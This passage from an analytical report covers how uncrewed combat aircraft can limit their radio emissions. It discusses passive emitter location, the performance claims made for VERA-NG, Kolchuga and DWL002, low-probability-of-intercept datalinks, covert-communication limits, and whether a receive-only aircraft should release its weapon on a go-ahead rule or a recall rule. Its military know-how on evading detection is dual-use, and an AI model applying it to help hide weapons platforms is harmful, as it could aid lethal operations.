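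All three stations must also receive the same signal. If an aircraft is above the nearest station's horizon but below the farthest's, the defender can detect it and may get a bearing, but cannot locate it from signal timing.

A third method compares frequency. Motion toward a receiver raises the frequency it measures and motion away lowers it, so receivers in different places measure slightly different values. *Comprehensive Review of Doppler Shift Localization Methods* (2026) notes that the method needs relative motion between the transmitter and the receivers, that errors of a few hertz already limit it in practice, and that it fails when the line between the receivers is nearly at right angles to the velocity. This happens when an aircraft flies straight at the midpoint between two ground stations, because both measure the same shift. At 250 metres per second and 1 GHz, from 200 km away,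 the aircraft would have to be a kilometre off that path before the two measurements differed by one hertz. The defender also does not know the aircraft's speed or heading, which affect the shift as much as position does. Frequency comparison is better suited to moving receivers looking for a stationary transmitter than to a ground defence looking for a bomber.

### Whether a short message is safer

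A slow-tuning receiver is less likely to be on the right channel during a short burst. But once enough receivers have recorded the burst, its brevity offers less protection than one might expect. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division lists the ability to handle brief transmissions as an advantage of time-difference location, and recent civilian research suggests the same.

Maul, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-precise TDoA-based Localization of Frequency Hopping LPWAN Transmitters*, tried to locate small sensors such as those that report meter readings. These sensors send each message as a series of bursts on changing frequencies, and each burst starts at a random point in the wave's cycle, which would normally limit the measurement to the narrow band of a single burst. The researchers compared the raw recordings from two receivers. Irregularities in the transmission, including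 the random starting points, were the same in both recordings and cancelled out, leaving only the difference in arrival time and the receivers' clock errors. They corrected the clock errors by having every receiver also pick up a public broadcast.

They then tested this with four receivers spread over a 3 km by 3 km area of the German town of Ilmenau and a transmitter of 20 milliwatts:

| Path to the receivers | Half of errors below | 90% of errors below |
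|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight to all four | about 10 m | about 17 m |
| At least one path blocked | 40 m | 430 m |

The large errors came from echoes that reached a receiver more strongly than the direct signal. The researchers removed outliers before calculating these figures, discarding up to a tenth of the measurements at some positions.

Neither encryption nor frequency hopping stops the method, because the receivers never have to decode the message. Maul and colleagues note this and name drones as a military application. An aircraft at altitude also usually has a clear path to the ground, so the better row of the table is more relevant. But their transmitter was stationary, in the middle of the network and a few kilometres from every receiver. That is the best geometry for locating it, so the 10-metre figure can't be assumed to hold for a jet 200 km outside a line of stations.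 The comparison also worked less well when the signal was weak, and it required the receivers to exchange a great deal of raw data.

Very short recordings may be enough for other systems too. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025) combines time and frequency differences from snapshots of less than 50 milliseconds to locate transmitters that interfere with satellite navigation. Its model assumes a stationary transmitter on the ground and moving receivers, whereas an air defence would have stationary receivers and a moving transmitter. A jet covers about 12 metres in 50 milliseconds, so its motion would hardly blur a single snapshot, but its unknown velocity is again the harder problem.

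A planner can count on a short message to lower the chance that a receiver is tuned to it and to keep the defender from getting a series of position fixes. However, it is unwise to assume that a message is too short to give the defender a single fix.

### Passive receivers in service

Czech engineers followed Ramona with Tamara, a truck-mounted system that entered service in 1987, and then with the VERA family, whose current version is VERA-NG. According to Stejskal, VERA-NG covers 50 MHz to 18 GHz out to 400 km, with up to 500 simultaneous tracks. C4ISRNET relays the same range, "possibly beyond", and describes the usual layout as three remote stations and a central one for processing. It says "even stealth aircraft are visible" because the signals detected include datalinks and identification transponders, but this is true only while the aircraft are transmitting.

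Kolchuga is a late Soviet design that a factory in Donetsk built and Ukraine later modernised. It uses three or four receivers tens of kilometres apart and can locate a transmitter by crossing bearings from two of them. In 2002 the US government accused Ukraine of selling it to Iraq, and the publicity gave it a lasting reputation. In a 1997 brochure, its maker claimed a sensitivity equivalent to −115 dBm. With the noise figure and threshold of the baseline example, a receiver reaches that sensitivity only if its bandwidth is about 13 kHz, which suits a voice radio but is far too narrow for a fast datalink.

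China has the YLC-20, which derives from Tamara, and the newer DWL002. The Diplomat's *How Effective Is China's New Anti-Stealth Radar System, Really* (2014) puts the DWL002's likely range at 400 to 500 km, with three stations working together. Malay Mail (2014) gives 400 km for fighters and 600 km for airborne early warning aircraft. A difference makes sense, since an early warning aircraft carries a very powerful radar, but power does not move the horizon. The formula gives the altitude at which a target would have to fly for each claim to hold, with the receiver's antenna 10 metres above flat ground:

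| Claim | Range (km) | Altitude needed (km) |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-NG | 400 | 9 |
| Earlier VERA, according to the Czech Armed Forces | 450 | 11 |
| DWL002 against early warning aircraft | 600 | 20 |
| Kolchuga, maker's brochure | 600 | 20 |
| Kolchuga, press reports | 800 | 36 |

The first two are ordinary cruising altitudes for a jet, but no combat aircraft flies at 36 km. Early warning aircraft fly at around 10 km, so a receiver 600 km away would have to be on a mountain about 2,000 metres high to hear one directly.

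All of these numbers come from makers, users or the press, and none is a measured result. ERA calls VERA-NG the only "battle proven" system of its kind, but that is a sales description with nothing a reviewer can check. Janes reported on a NATO trial that combined passive radars from several countries, a Polish military radar and a Turkish receiver that tracks transmitters. One of the scientists involved said it was the first time anyone had combined active and passive radar detections in a military network. The trial was progress in joining sensors together, but it did not establish how accurately any of them could locate a stealthy aircraft from a brief transmission. The Diplomat wrote in 2014 that the United States and western Europe had given up such systems because of poor accuracy. NATO's interest since then makes it doubtful that this is still true, but the lack of an accuracy figure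 is still a good reason for caution.

The physics is better evidence for the general claim than the brochures are. A well-placed network of this kind could plausibly detect a 10-watt broadcast from several hundred kilometres away and locate its source to within a few kilometres or better. A reviewer should accept that much without a trial result, but ask for evidence of any stronger claim.

### Passive radar, which also works against a silent aircraft

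Tamara, VERA and Kolchuga detect an aircraft by receiving its own transmissions. Newspapers often call them "anti-stealth radar" or "passive radar", but Air Power Australia, a website of technical defence analysis, rejects both labels as completely incorrect. Passive radar also transmits nothing, but it looks for the faint echo that an aircraft returns from somebody else's signal, such as a television or radio broadcast. If an aircraft turns off every transmitter, VERA-NG can no longer detect it, but a passive radar can detect it just as well as before.

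The strength of that echo is

S = P_t G_t G_r λ² σ / ((4π)³ R₁² R₂²)

where P_t and G_t describe the broadcast station, R₁ is the distance from the station to the aircraft and R₂ the distance from the aircraft to the receiver. The radar signature σ is back in the equation, so stealth can still help. It helps less than usual, for two reasons. Designers shape an aircraft mainly to send energy away from the radar that sent it, and here the receiver is somewhere else. FM radio also has a wavelength of about three metres, and stealth is weaker at metre wavelengths. Rules of thumb put detection ranges at up to 150 km with FM stations, over 300 km with powerful television transmitters and a few tens of kilometres with weaker digital signals.

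Army Recognition says that Twinvis, a German passive radar, tracks targets in three dimensions and negates radar-absorbent material. Asia Times summarises a more cautious assessment that Eric Hundman wrote in March 2025 for a US Air Force research institute on China. He finds that passive radars can often detect stealth aircraft, but that their uses remain relatively limited because they depend on unpredictable outside signals, a narrow range of frequencies and fairly unsophisticated processing. Some of the bolder claims are based only on calculations. The University of Marburg's *Can China's BeiDou radar detect F-22 stealth fighters* (2024) describes a Chinese design that would use signals from navigation satellites, and gives its estimated performance against a hypothetical F-22.

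The case for radio silence weakens as passive radar improves, because a defender that can already track the aircraft by its echoes gains less from hearing it transmit. A programme office that uses the need for silence to justify cutting off the human operator should be able to say which sensors it expects the aircraft to face.

### What has to happen after a fix

Air defences need more than a fix on an aircraft's position to shoot it down. Stejskal's presentation divides ground-based air defence into detection, identification, location, targeting and engagement, with the passive receiver contributing to the early steps and the missile system taking over for the later ones.

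The defender first has to decide that the signals at the various stations came from one transmitter, and whose it is. Over a busy region there may be hundreds of airliners, friendly aircraft and ground radios on the air. A library of known signals helps, if somebody has recorded this one before. The position then has to reach people who can act on it. Stejskal says that VERA-NG can be set to update its output every 1 to 15 seconds, and that a combined air picture from several sensors runs several seconds late. During all this the aircraft keeps moving. If it goes quiet again after one message, the defender does not know which way it turned:

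| Time since the fix | Distance flown at 250 m/s | Area where it could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 250 m | 0.2 km² |
| 15 seconds | 3.75 km | 44 km² |
| 1 minute | 15 km | 700 km² |
| 5 minutes | 75 km | 17,700 km² |

Within a minute of a fix, the aircraft's movement adds far more uncertainty about its position than the error in the original fix, whether that was 34 metres or 3.5 km. If the aircraft transmits continuously, as it does when sending live video, the enemy can keep updating the fix and work out its course and speed. At the same 10 watts, a single message can therefore be a modest risk and a video stream a severe one, which matters when deciding whether to transmit near a target.

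After that, the defender has to locate the aircraft more precisely. It can point a radar at the right patch of sky, so that the radar concentrates its energy there instead of searching everywhere. But if the radar detects the aircraft only at 30 km, like the generic radar facing the smallest signature in the earlier table, it can't follow up a fix 200 km away. A fighter can fly to the area and search with its own radar or a heat sensor. Finally, a missile has to guide itself or receive guidance all the way to a moving target. Stejskal shows VERA-NG connected directly to a missile unit for acquisition and engagement, in a scenario that the slides label fictive and that ERA's simulator generated.

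The war in Ukraine shows that transmitters on the ground can be detected, located and attacked. *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* (McGovern, 2025), an article by a US Army captain, says that Russian forces have used direction finding to locate the stations from which Ukrainians control drones, which allowed them to fire on the stations. The article relies on newspaper reporting from 2023 for this. A Hoover Institution note from about 2026 says more generally that electronic warfare sensors are good at pinpointing both drones and their control consoles by their radio signals. Neither source says how many transmitters were located or how accurately.

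A control station is also a far easier target than a jet because it stays in one place for minutes or hours, often within artillery range, and a shell can hit it without tracking it. The Ukrainian evidence shows that armies routinely use radio signals to target the sender, but it gives little indication of how often they could target a fast aircraft that transmits once and turns away.

Sending a command to a receive-only aircraft can also reveal where the sender is. McGovern advises ground units to put their antennas more than a kilometre from the command post where possible, and to avoid transmitting at regular times. A controller in a crewed aircraft near the front can't get that far from the antenna, and may have reasons to stay silent even when the uncrewed aircraft needs an answer.

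A defender can also benefit from a fix without attacking the aircraft. The defender learns from one detection that a raid is under way, and from two or three roughly where it is heading. Radar crews can then turn their radars on or off, fighters can take off, and a mobile missile launcher with five minutes' warning can leave the place where the raid's planners expected it.

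## Choosing a datalink that is harder to detect

A low-probability-of-intercept link is a datalink designed to be hard for unintended listeners to detect. The aircraft still transmits, so the link is a compromise between radio silence and open contact. Kostis treats such emissions as the active half of stealth.

Most techniques change one of the inputs to the intercept equation. The sender can use less power, direct less of it toward the listener, or make the listener let in more noise. The intended receiver still has to get the message, so the useful measure is how much better it can pick up the signal than the listener can.

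### The baseline example with a directional antenna

The baseline aircraft sent 10 watts at 1 GHz equally in all directions. Suppose it now sends 1 watt at 15 GHz through a directional antenna with a gain of 30 dB in the main beam and −10 dB in the sidelobes, the other directions in which every antenna leaks some power. The signal fills 50 MHz, and this wider band raises the weakest signal the same listener can detect from −89 to −79 dBm.

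| Item | Outside the beam | Inside the beam |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter power (1 W) | 30 dBm | 30 dBm |
| Aircraft's antenna gain | −10 dB | 30 dB |
| Listener's antenna gain | 20 dB | 20 dB |
| Loss the signal can suffer on the way | 119 dB | 159 dB |
| Intercept range at 1 W | about 1.4 km | about 140 km |
| Intercept range at 0.01 W | about 140 m | about 14 km |

Cutting the power a hundredfold divides both detection ranges by ten, but the range inside the beam is still a hundred times the range outside it. The link's safety therefore depends on where listeners are relative to the beam. The beam is about 6 degrees wide, so 100 km away it covers a strip about 10 km across. A listener in that strip receives as much power as if the aircraft were broadcasting 1,000 watts in all directions.

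A reviewer therefore needs to know where the aircraft and the defenders' receivers are likely to be, as well as the datalink's specifications. If a controller flies behind an uncrewed aircraft that is heading into defended airspace, the controller transmits commands toward the defenders, while the uncrewed aircraft transmits its replies away from them. Once the uncrewed aircraft is deep inside the defences, there may be receivers all around it, including in the direction of its replies.

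### What each technique gains and costs

Narrow beams are practical mainly at high frequencies. At 15 GHz, an antenna with 30 dB of gain needs a face about 18 cm square, which fits in an aircraft's skin, but at 1 GHz the face would have to be about 2.7 metres square. A single beam also reaches only one partner at a time, or a few close together, whereas a broadcast reaches a whole formation.

Spreading the signal over a wide band lowers its power at each frequency, often below the noise. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) describes the two usual ways of doing this. In direct-sequence spreading, the sender multiplies the signal by a fast, random-looking pattern, and the receiver uses the same pattern to recover it. In frequency hopping, the sender changes channel for each symbol, in an order known only to the receiver. A listener without the pattern has to take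 in the whole band. If that band is 100 times as wide, the intercept range falls to a tenth, as it did in the baseline table. Spreading lowers the data rate for the spectrum used, and it requires accurate clocks at both ends and a secret that the aircraft has to carry over enemy territory. It works less well against a listener that averages what it receives over time, because averaging evens out the noise. The range then falls only to about a third.

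With power control, the aircraft transmits only as much power as its partner needs. If the partner is 50 km away, has an antenna like the aircraft's own and needs a signal ten times as strong as its noise, 6 milliwatts is enough, and 1 watt is about 160 times more than necessary. At 6 milliwatts, a listener in the beam has to come within about 11 km to detect the signal. However, ADBR points out that any cut in power makes the link easier to jam. A link with no power to spare fails at the first interference, and raising the power to overcome it makes the aircraft easier to detect.

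Short bursts may escape a slow-tuning receiver, but they need more power. Sending the same message in a tenth of the time takes ten times the power, so a receiver that monitors the whole band can detect it from about three times as far away.

Radio signals at some frequencies fade quickly because air absorbs them. Near the ground, oxygen absorbs about 15 dB per kilometre at 60 GHz. If the intended receiver is 2 km away and a listener is 10 km away, the signal reaching the listener is 14 dB weaker because of distance and another 120 dB weaker because of absorption. A 60 GHz link therefore protects messages within a close formation very well, but it can't reach a distant headquarters. The thinner air at cruising altitude absorbs much less, so a designer can't rely on the ground-level figure.

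A laser beam can be far narrower than a radio beam. A beam one ten-thousandth of a radian wide is 10 metres across at 100 km, and a radio receiver cannot detect it. Both aircraft have to aim that precisely while moving and vibrating, through a window that must not spoil their stealthy shape. Cloud blocks the beam, as it blocked the F-117's targeting laser in 1991, so a laser suits two aircraft above the weather better than an aircraft that has to descend through it.

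Listeners on the ground can pick up only the sidelobes of a beam aimed up at a satellite. Using a low-orbit satellite makes the link even harder to detect because the aircraft can transmit with less power. A satellite at 550 km is about 65 times closer than one in geostationary orbit, so the aircraft needs only about 1/4,000 of the power for the same signal with the same antennas. But the satellite crosses the sky within minutes, so the antenna has to follow it and then switch to the next. If the only available satellite is near the horizon, the beam passes through airspace where an enemy aircraft may be listening.

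Two papers on hidden satellite links suggest what planners would need to know. *Optimal Beamforming for Uplink Covert Communication in MIMO GEO Satellite-Terrestrial Systems* (2026) presents a way to choose the beam and the antenna's orientation together when several listeners have a clear view of the sender. Its first analysis assumes that the sender knows the signal paths to all the listeners perfectly, but an aircraft over hostile territory will not know them perfectly. *Uncertain Location Transmitter and UAV-Aided Warden Based LEO Satellite Covert Communication Systems* (2025) puts the listener on an uncrewed aircraft and finds that the listener's chance of detecting the transmission depends on how long a stretch of signal it examines at a time.

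### The square-root law

A listener with enough time can find signals well below the noise, so there must be a limit to how much anyone can send undetected. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) shows that a sender can reliably and undetectably transmit only a number of bits proportional to √n over n uses of a noisy channel. A channel use is one opportunity to send one symbol, and a 50 MHz link offers about 100 million a second.

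The reason is that the sender has to hide its energy within the random variation of the noise. If the noise at the listener has an average power of σ², the listener collects about σ²n of noise energy over n uses, and this total varies randomly by roughly σ²√n. The sender's average power per use must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√n. At such low power, the number of bits per use is proportional to the power, so the total number of bits over n uses is proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n. A transmission 100 times as long can therefore carry only ten times as many bits.

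Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing a real transmission. Guessing without the receiver gives α + β = 1. In the law, "undetectably" means that α + β stays above 1 − ε, where ε is as small as the sender chooses. If the sender exceeds the limit, then as n grows, either the listener becomes almost certain to detect the transmission or the partner can't decode it.

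The law assumes steady, random noise of known strength at both the partner's and the listener's receivers. The listener may know how the equipment works and when and on what frequencies the sender might transmit, but not a secret the sender and partner shared beforehand. The partners can use each secret code for only one message. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, note that repeating a transmission raises the listener's chance of detecting it. The limit therefore applies to everything the aircraft sends during a mission, and ten messages that are each within it can exceed it together.

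Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, derive the constant as well as the square root. For weak signals it amounts to

bits = A √(δn) / ln 2

where A is the partner's signal-to-noise ratio divided by the listener's, and δ limits how different the listener's measurements may look with and without a transmission. Setting δ to 0.02 ensures that a listener deciding whether anyone is transmitting is right at most 55 percent of the time. With ideal equipment, a 50 MHz link and a listener as far away as the partner, this gives:

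| What the listener receives | A | Bits in one second |
|---|---|---|
| As good a signal as the partner | 1 | 2,000 |
| The main beam, with an antenna 10 dB worse than the partner's | 10 | 20,000 |
| Only the sidelobes, with the same worse antenna | 100,000 | about 100 million |

The last figure uses the full capacity formula because the signal at the partner is no longer weak. A compressed photograph of the target might take 400,000 bits. In the first case, sending it under the law would take about 11 hours, while in the last the aircraft could send it in well under a second. Better links can therefore shorten the silence a great deal where the geometry is good, but they allow little more than short messages where a listener may be in the beam.

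Real equipment is still far from these limits. In *Experimental Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio* (2025), Bali, Bailey and colleagues describe what they believe was the first test of the law by radio. They connected a sender, an intended receiver, a listener and a noise source by cable and ran 500 trials at each of ten durations, from 0.05 to 15 seconds. The amount of data grew roughly as the law predicts, but even the longest transmissions carried only about 80 bits, enough for a yes or no or a set of coordinates. The radios shared one clock, and each trial began with a signal that was not hidden. On moving aircraft, the receiver would have to keep correcting for changes in the signal's path. Ordinary radios do this with regular reference signals, which Bali and colleagues say the law makes ineffective.

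A sender can hide more data when the listener knows less. According to Bash and colleagues, sending a message of a few seconds at an unknown time of day has this effect because the listener has to search the whole day. If the listener is unsure how strong the noise is, the amount of hidden data can grow in proportion to n. Friendly transmitters can create that uncertainty deliberately, and *Covert Communication with Spatially Heterogeneous User Cooperation Against a Geometry-Aware Warden* (2026) cites a scheme in which the transmitter nearest the listener adds noise. Hiding beneath someone else's broadcast is less reliable because a listener who can reconstruct the broadcast can subtract it. Ahmadi and colleagues show that only the remaining noise then conceals the message.

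The law also shows why 1.4 km is not a firm boundary in the directional example. That calculation assumed the listener needed a signal 20 times the noise power in a single look. A listener that averages, and knows the noise level to within 1 dB, can detect a signal of about a quarter of the noise power, which extends the range outside the beam to about 12 km. An ideal listener that knew the noise exactly and averaged for a full second could in theory detect the sidelobes from over 200 km. No real receiver can do this among other signals, but whether a link is undetectable still depends on how long the listener averages and how accurately it knows the noise level.

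### What recent papers on uncrewed aircraft add

Much of the recent work treats the aircraft's route as part of the radio design. *Energy-Efficient UAV Covert Communications via Metaheuristic Optimization* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing route, altitude and transmit power together when an aircraft is within range of several ground receivers. These receivers pool their measurements and jam the aircraft's communication partner, and the position of each is known only to within a certain radius. The method caps the total power that reaches the receivers, so the aircraft can transmit with more power when it is far from them.

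The results come from simulations of an aircraft with a single antenna and no narrow beam. The cap also applies to each time slot separately, which is a serious gap if the law on budgets is correct. A receiver that adds up its evidence over the whole flight might detect a transmission it would miss in any one slot. *Joint Probabilistic Shaping and Symbol-Level Precoding for Covert LEO Satellite Downlinks* (2026) addresses this problem for satellites. A listener in one place can combine what it receives as a satellite passes, so the sender has to limit the evidence from the whole session. The sender can do this for every position in a region without knowing where in it the listener is.

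*Integrated Sensing and Covert Communication In Low-Altitude Networks* (2026) describes an uncrewed aircraft that collects data from ground stations while jamming the listener. This may well hide the ground stations, but it would suit a stealthy aircraft poorly, because the aircraft would have to transmit continuously to receive data.

### Pointing errors and antenna echoes

A narrow beam must be aimed accurately to reach the other aircraft. At 20 km, the edge of a 6-degree beam is only about 1 km from its centre, and an aircraft crossing the beam at 250 metres per second covers that distance in about four seconds. Aircraft in regular contact can keep correcting each other's aim. A controller who wants to recall a receive-only aircraft has to aim at its planned position, and the signal may miss if the aircraft has turned to avoid a radar. The controller can use a wider beam or sweep a narrow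 one across the sky, but both send more energy toward possible listeners.

The beam also continues past the partner aircraft, so a planner has to check for enemy receivers in the airspace and on the ground behind that aircraft, as well as between the two aircraft.

The antenna can make the aircraft easier to detect by radar. A flat metal plate that squarely faces a radar has a signature of 4πA²/λ², where A is the plate's area and λ is the radar's wavelength. For a plate 18 cm on a side and a radar at 10 GHz, the signature is about 15 square metres, larger than that of the unstealthy aircraft in the first radar table. Designers can tilt the antenna away from likely radars, set it flush with the skin and cover it with material that lets through only the link's frequencies. The F-117 avoided the problem by retracting its antennas, but only when it was not using the radio. An aircraft that needs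 beams in every direction needs several antennas, and each takes up skin that designers would prefer to leave unaltered.

### Links in service

| Link | How it transmits | Which aircraft share it |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | In all directions, hopping between channels around 1 GHz | Most NATO combat aircraft |
| Intra-Flight Data Link (IFDL) | With features similar to MADL's | F-22s only |
| Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL) | In narrow beams, in the K band | F-35s; no others publicly known in 2020 |
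| Low-orbit satellite link | Up to a passing satellite | Aircraft with a suitable terminal |

The survey *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026) describes links such as Link 16 as resistant to jamming, but jamming resistance does not hide the sender. In 2020 the F-22 could only receive Link 16, and ADBR doubted that anyone would want a stealthy aircraft to transmit on it anyway.

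IFDL and MADL are better suited to stealth, but they use incompatible signals, so an F-22 and an F-35 cannot exchange data over them directly. The US Air Force has experimented with gateways that translate between the two. A gateway adds another transmitter, and if it fails, each formation has only its own link. A CCA that works with both fighters would need both links, a gateway, or a third link that all three aircraft carry.

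Satellite links are one candidate. On 24 February 2026, an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet that stands in for a CCA in tests, used a link through low-orbit satellites during a large exercise. According to its maker, GA-ASI (2026), the jet also tracked airborne targets with an infrared sensor and estimated their distance without radar. The company says this lets its aircraft find targets "while remaining fully passive". The sensor is passive, but the jet transmitted whenever it sent a message to a satellite.

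In a test that GA-ASI (2026) reported in May, an F-35 pilot used a similar link to send new waypoints and manoeuvres to an airborne MQ-20, which sent back tracks of other aircraft. Because the F-35 was parked on the ground, the test did not show whether a stealth fighter can keep such a link while manoeuvring. These links can carry a lot of data. During an April 2023 flight, GA-ASI (2023) used one to retrain and replace the AI software that was flying the jet. Seapower Magazine's *USMC Valkyrie Demonstrates Beyond-Line-Of-Sight C2 in Flight at Test Range* (2026) reports that Kratos announced in August 2026 that a US Marine Corps version of its Valkyrie had demonstrated command and control beyond line of sight.

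GA-ASI's two 2026 statements don't give the distance at which a receiver could detect the aircraft, and ADBR gives no such figure for IFDL or MADL. Governments have good reason to keep these figures secret. Without them, "low probability of intercept" describes only what the designers intended. A reviewer with the right clearance can ask which receivers the testers used, where the receivers were relative to the beam, how long they listened and how often they detected the link. Good results for short messages within a formation would not show that live video is hard to detect when sent from a target area with receivers on all sides.

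## Deciding what the aircraft may send and what it may only receive

Once planners know roughly which transmissions a defender could detect, they can decide which ones to allow in each phase of a mission. Nearly all the restrictions in this emission plan apply to sending. The receivers can stay on from take-off to landing, so a person may be able to stop or redirect the aircraft even when it is not sending back sensor data.

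### An emission plan by phase

For a strike on a fixed target, a generic plan might look like this:

| Phase | The aircraft sends | The controller knows | The controller can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | Position, faults, sensor images, IFF replies | Nearly everything | Change the plan or cancel the flight |
| Transit | A short status report at set times | Position and health at the last report | Reroute, retarget or recall |
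| Approach | Nothing | The planned position, and whatever other sensors show | Redirect, recall, give or withhold a go-ahead |
| Attack | Nothing, except a laser if the weapon needs one | The planned time of release | Recall, until the weapon leaves |
| Exit | Nothing until a set boundary, then a report | Nothing new until that report | Redirect, or hold back a second strike |

The controller's information quickly goes out of date once the aircraft stops reporting. If the approach takes 40 minutes at 250 metres per second, the aircraft flies 600 km after its last report, and the controller can only assume that it has followed the plan. The aircraft may still have very good information about its surroundings, since a passive sensor like the MQ-20's infrared one works without transmitting, but the controller would see none of it with the datalink off.

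For each message, planners need to ask who needs it, how soon, and what happens if it never arrives. The answers depend on how many decisions the mission leaves until after take-off. McGovern advises ground units that stricter emission levels generally suit operations with less frequent decisions and less manoeuvre. He also describes a 1988 exercise in Germany in which an American division moved 4,534 vehicles over 150 km in 42 hours under "radio listening silence", the army's term for receive-only. The division rehearsed the move, and placed military police and staff officers at the refuelling and repair halts to sort out problems and pass on essential reports. An aircraft over enemy territory has no halts where people can do this. Keeping it silent on the way to a bridge may be sensible, but if a plan does the same for a hunt for mobile missile launchers, a reviewer should ask who will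 make the decisions that come up on the way.

### Listening without answering

Some military datalinks already let a participant receive without transmitting. Link 16 divides every 12 seconds into 1,536 time slots and assigns each participant slots in which to transmit. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a manual for all four US services, explains that the network keeps working whether or not any particular unit takes part, so an aircraft can leave its slots empty.

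To receive messages while silent, the aircraft needs the same encryption keys as the sender, one for the transmission and one for the message inside it, and its clock has to match the network's. Ground crews have to load these keys, including any that take effect during the flight, and the aircraft should join the network before it stops transmitting.

When an aircraft only receives, other friendly aircraft have a harder time locating it, as happened with the F-22 on Link 16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-22 and the F-35 Are Struggling to Talk to Each Other* (2018) quotes the director of the Air National Guard warning that other aircraft could not fire on the enemy without first establishing the F-22's position through "multiple radio calls". Older fighters could not track it with their own sensors either. The Air Force planned to start fitting F-22s in 2021 with a version of Link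 16 that could transmit. An uncrewed aircraft in strict silence would not answer radio calls, so planners would have to reserve airspace for it and keep friendly aircraft and missiles out.

### Two default rules for releasing a weapon

A receive-only aircraft needs a rule for what to do when it receives no message. Under a go-ahead rule, it releases a weapon only if it has received an order to do so. Under a recall rule, it releases the weapon unless it has received an order not to. Both rules assume that people chose the target and set any other conditions before take-off.

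With a perfect link, the two rules would give the same results. Suppose instead that a broadcast gets through 95 percent of the time, and that commanders plan 1,000 strikes and decide during the flight to cancel 100 of them:

| Error | Go-ahead rule | Recall rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approved strikes that do not happen | 45 of 900 | 0 |
| Cancelled strikes that happen anyway | 0 | 5 of 100 |

The recall rule produces fewer errors, but each one is an attack that a human tried to stop. If a share q of strikes needs cancelling, the go-ahead rule does less harm whenever an unwanted strike is more than (1 − q)/q times as bad as a lost one. That threshold is 9 in this example, and 99 if commanders cancel only one strike in a hundred. Most people would probably consider bombing a bus well over nine times as bad as returning without bombing a bridge. The comparison is harder if the target is a missile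 launcher about to fire on a city, because losing that strike can also kill people.

If nobody learns about the bus, neither rule prevents the strike, because the controller would send the go-ahead or see no reason to send a recall. If the controller is still deciding or has left the desk, or their station has lost power, the aircraft keeps the weapon under the go-ahead rule but releases it under the recall rule. A record showing that nobody sent a recall is therefore not evidence that anyone considered the strike during the flight.

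An enemy can also exploit the go-ahead rule by jamming the message to protect the target. This is the best military argument for the recall rule, under which jamming does not prevent the attack. But under that rule, jamming, even for an unrelated purpose, can block the recall message from the only human who could have stopped the attack.

Planners can combine the rules by requiring a go-ahead and still accepting a recall afterwards. They can also make the go-ahead expire. If the controller broadcasts it every minute and each copy is valid for three minutes, the controller can withdraw consent by stopping the broadcasts, without having to get a message to the aircraft. The go-ahead may take up to three minutes to expire, and the aircraft flies 45 km in that time, so a recall is still worth sending. A few minutes of jamming would also cancel the strike.

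### The fail-safe procedure for nuclear bombers

The US Air Force adopted a go-ahead rule for its nuclear bombers in 1958. It feared a Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground, so it wanted to get them airborne on a warning that might prove false. The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, dated 10 March, describes the procedure, then called "Fail Safe". Crews learned before take-off where on their route they had to turn back unless they had received the "go" word. In tests, the Air Force had got the word to 95 percent of the aircraft, and it expected to approach 100 percent soon.

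President Eisenhower asked that April whether bombers could wait near the turning point in case the order came late. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*, the military chiefs liked the idea, but the war plans used almost all of each aircraft's range, so only a small percentage had the fuel to wait. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, writes that the bombers would orbit at their fail-safe points until orders came, but if the chiefs were right, most of them didn't have enough fuel to do so.

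An uncrewed aircraft faces the same constraint, so a planner who wants a late human decision must allow fuel for the wait. Waiting half an hour at cruising speed uses about 450 km of flight, which takes 225 km off the distance at which the aircraft can attack and still get home.

From September to December 1958, B-52 bombers from a base in Maine stayed in the air around the clock in a trial called Head Start. Headquarters sent them frequent test messages marked "no answer required" (Burr 2010). A crew that received one knew its receiver was working without having to transmit. An uncrewed aircraft could run the same check and turn back if the test messages stopped. Frequent tests would also make it harder for a listener to notice when a real order went out.

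Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a 1958 press account, reports that bomber crews had several ways to verify an order. They cross-checked the message and its frequency to guard against decoys, checked the order with their base, and needed a further message to confirm it. Headquarters could still recall them at any point before they dropped their bombs. A silent aircraft can't check with its base, so it has to verify the order from the message alone, for example with a code that works only once.

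The bombers' safeguard was a rule that crews agreed to follow. Major Don Clawson, an Air Force pilot cited by Burr, wrote that the B-52 had no electronic lock to stop a crew from arming and dropping its weapons, and that he was amazed in retrospect at the total reliance on the crews' integrity. On an uncrewed aircraft, software would apply the rule. It wouldn't break the rule out of conviction or panic, but one programming error could affect every aircraft in the fleet. A separate weapons lock that opens only on a valid go-ahead would protect against some of these errors.

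The 1958 memorandum also promised that the bombers could take off on a false alarm without "the slightest risk". This was too optimistic even if every crew obeyed, because a rule that sends aircraft home doesn't protect people if the aircraft crash on the way. The United States later kept armed B-52s constantly airborne, but ended the practice after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive debris.

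### Repeating the message

The obvious remedy for a 5 percent failure rate is to repeat the message. If failures are independent, the chance of missing all three broadcasts is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.01 percent (one in 8,000).

Independence means that losing the first message makes losing the second no more likely. Jamming breaks this assumption, because a jammer that blocks the first broadcast is probably still on for the third. Terrain can also block several broadcasts in a row. If an aircraft flies 1 km from a ridge 700 metres higher than it, the ridge blocks every satellite on that side that is less than 35 degrees above the horizon. Following the ridge for 60 km takes four minutes, and three broadcasts sent from a blocked satellite within one of those minutes would all fail. With the wrong encryption key, every broadcast would fail, however many were sent.

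Let c be the chance that something blocks all the broadcasts together, and f the chance that each one fails separately when nothing does. The chance of missing all three is then c + (1 − c)f³. In each row below, a single broadcast still fails 5 percent of the time:

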